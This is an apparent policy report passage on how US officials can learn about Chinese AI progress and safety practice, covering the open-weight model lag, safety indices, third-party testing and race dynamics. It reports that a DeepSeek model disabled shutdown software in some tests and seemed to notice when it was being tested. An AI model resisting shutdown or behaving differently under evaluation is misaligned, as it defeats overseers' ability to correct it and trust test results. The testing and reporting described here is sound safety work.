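Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. This figure compares ways of releasing a model, but people may quote it as the gap between the US and China because many leading open-weight models are Chinese.

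An official deciding on a four-month pause needs to know whether China might be only three months behind, but not whether it is seven months behind or nine. More work on the average gap is therefore worth less to her than a search for skills in which the gap is smaller, such as hacking, where GLM-5.2 was only four months behind.

### Safety practice inside the companies

Testers can download a model, but they can't see how a company decides whether to release it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tries to judge this in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts use public documents and an optional company survey to grade companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−, but so did the American companies xAI and Meta, so a low grade is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese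 attitude. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI.

The index rewards companies for publishing what they do. The July 2025 edition failed both DeepSeek and Zhipu, but the institute warned that Chinese business culture puts less weight on public self-regulation, and that Chinese companies rely on it less because the state already regulates AI. A company could test thoroughly, tell only its regulator and still get a bad grade, or it could raise its grade by publishing an excellent policy that it doesn't follow.

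Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, sees more of the Chinese side. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover regulation, technical research and company practice, using Chinese sources that few American officials read. In 2025 it reported that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, and that Chinese research papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. Later that year it began publishing its own test results for Chinese, American and European models on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But standards and papers don't show what happens in a laboratory just before a launch. Concordia also advises the industry it describes and advised the organisers of China's main AI conference in 2025, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with both.

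Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, has tested how a DeepSeek model behaves as an agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that V4.1 Flash disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests in which it received a warning. This fell to 2 percent when Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun says it received no money or special access from DeepSeek. That a Chinese group could publish such a result about a national champion suggests that Beijing tolerates some public criticism of Chinese AI safety.

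If its account is true, Moonshot has done more than make a written promise. The Russian business magazine Inc. reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and accepted that the model would be worse at finding software flaws. American testers could check this once they had the weights, but they still wouldn't know whether Moonshot feared misuse or an American ban. The White House had accused it in the summer of using forbidden chips and of training on Anthropic's outputs.

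Public sources contain very little about two items in the earlier table, so outsiders don't know how far Chinese laboratories use AI to build their next models or what instructions officials give them in private. State influence is visible mainly in censorship. In one comparison, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of a set of Communist Party talking points. This shows that Chinese developers take political instructions seriously, but it doesn't show whether officials have given them any about loss of control.

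### Four ways to learn more

| Method | Cost | Reliability | Risk of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | High, and exposure could damage the talks | Best for secret projects and private orders, but patchy | High, through double agents and planted documents |
| Technical talks | Low, apart from what American experts may give away | Good on what officials worry about, weak on what laboratories do | High, unless the United States can check the answers |
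| Research ties | Low | Good on methods and ideas | Moderate, since Chinese researchers may have to follow an official line |
| Third-party evaluation | Low for models that anyone can download | Good on the abilities and safeguards of released models | Lower, though a company can keep a stronger model private |

Third-party evaluation is the best place to start because testers can repeat each other's work. But they could lose access to the weights of new Chinese models. According to Inc., China has required companies since 16 October to register exports of some AI technology, including open-weight models. The rule doesn't apply to weights that companies have already published. If it keeps new weights in China, American testers will have to use Chinese companies' online services, which those companies can monitor or close.

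Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fangcun said that the DeepSeek model often appeared to notice it was being tested, so it may be less careful in normal use. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committee put some of its evidence in a classified annex. As is common with intelligence, officials may have good reasons to believe something about China that they can't show to companies, allies or voters.

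Research ties survive political quarrels fairly well. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, notes that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019 and written a shared glossary. The essay argues that Washington should treat such contacts as "intelligence, not concession" and invite the participants to brief Congress. It also concedes that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's. One answer is to ask about things the United States can check. If Chinese researchers accurately describe the weaknesses of a released model, Americans have a little more reason to believe what those researchers say about models Americans can't download.

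Any sign loses value once Beijing knows that Washington relies on it. The sign that only 10 percent of rivals would show was worth 2.5 points, but it would be worth nothing if American officials announced that they were looking for it and 40 percent of rivals then faked it. Officials should prefer signs that are hard to fake, and should not reveal that they rely on some of the others.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

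Free information can leave someone with a rival worse off, because each side reacts to what the other knows, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. This can't happen to someone deciding alone, because she can ignore what she learns.

Suppose American labs plan three months of safety tests because everyone thinks China is well behind. Then American spies report that a Chinese lab is only three weeks behind. The US government presses the American labs to finish in two weeks, and Chinese developers notice the hurry and shorten their own tests. Each country has learned more about the other, but the shorter tests put both in greater danger.

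People already use similar estimates of the US lead in AI to argue for opposite policies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". ChinaTalk assumes much the same gap but argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because Chinese developers depend so much on American advances. A better measurement wouldn't settle this disagreement unless both sides said beforehand what size of gap would change their minds. Before officials commission the next estimate, they could also decide how it would affect their policy, for example how short the lead would have to be for them to cut a safety test.

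They can also put more effort into learning facts that don't reveal who is winning, such as how a Chinese company protects its weights or handles an accident. News about the gap is harder to avoid because private groups publish rankings every week. Refusing to measure the gap would also be dangerous, since officials who wrongly feared that China was three weeks behind would cut the same tests.
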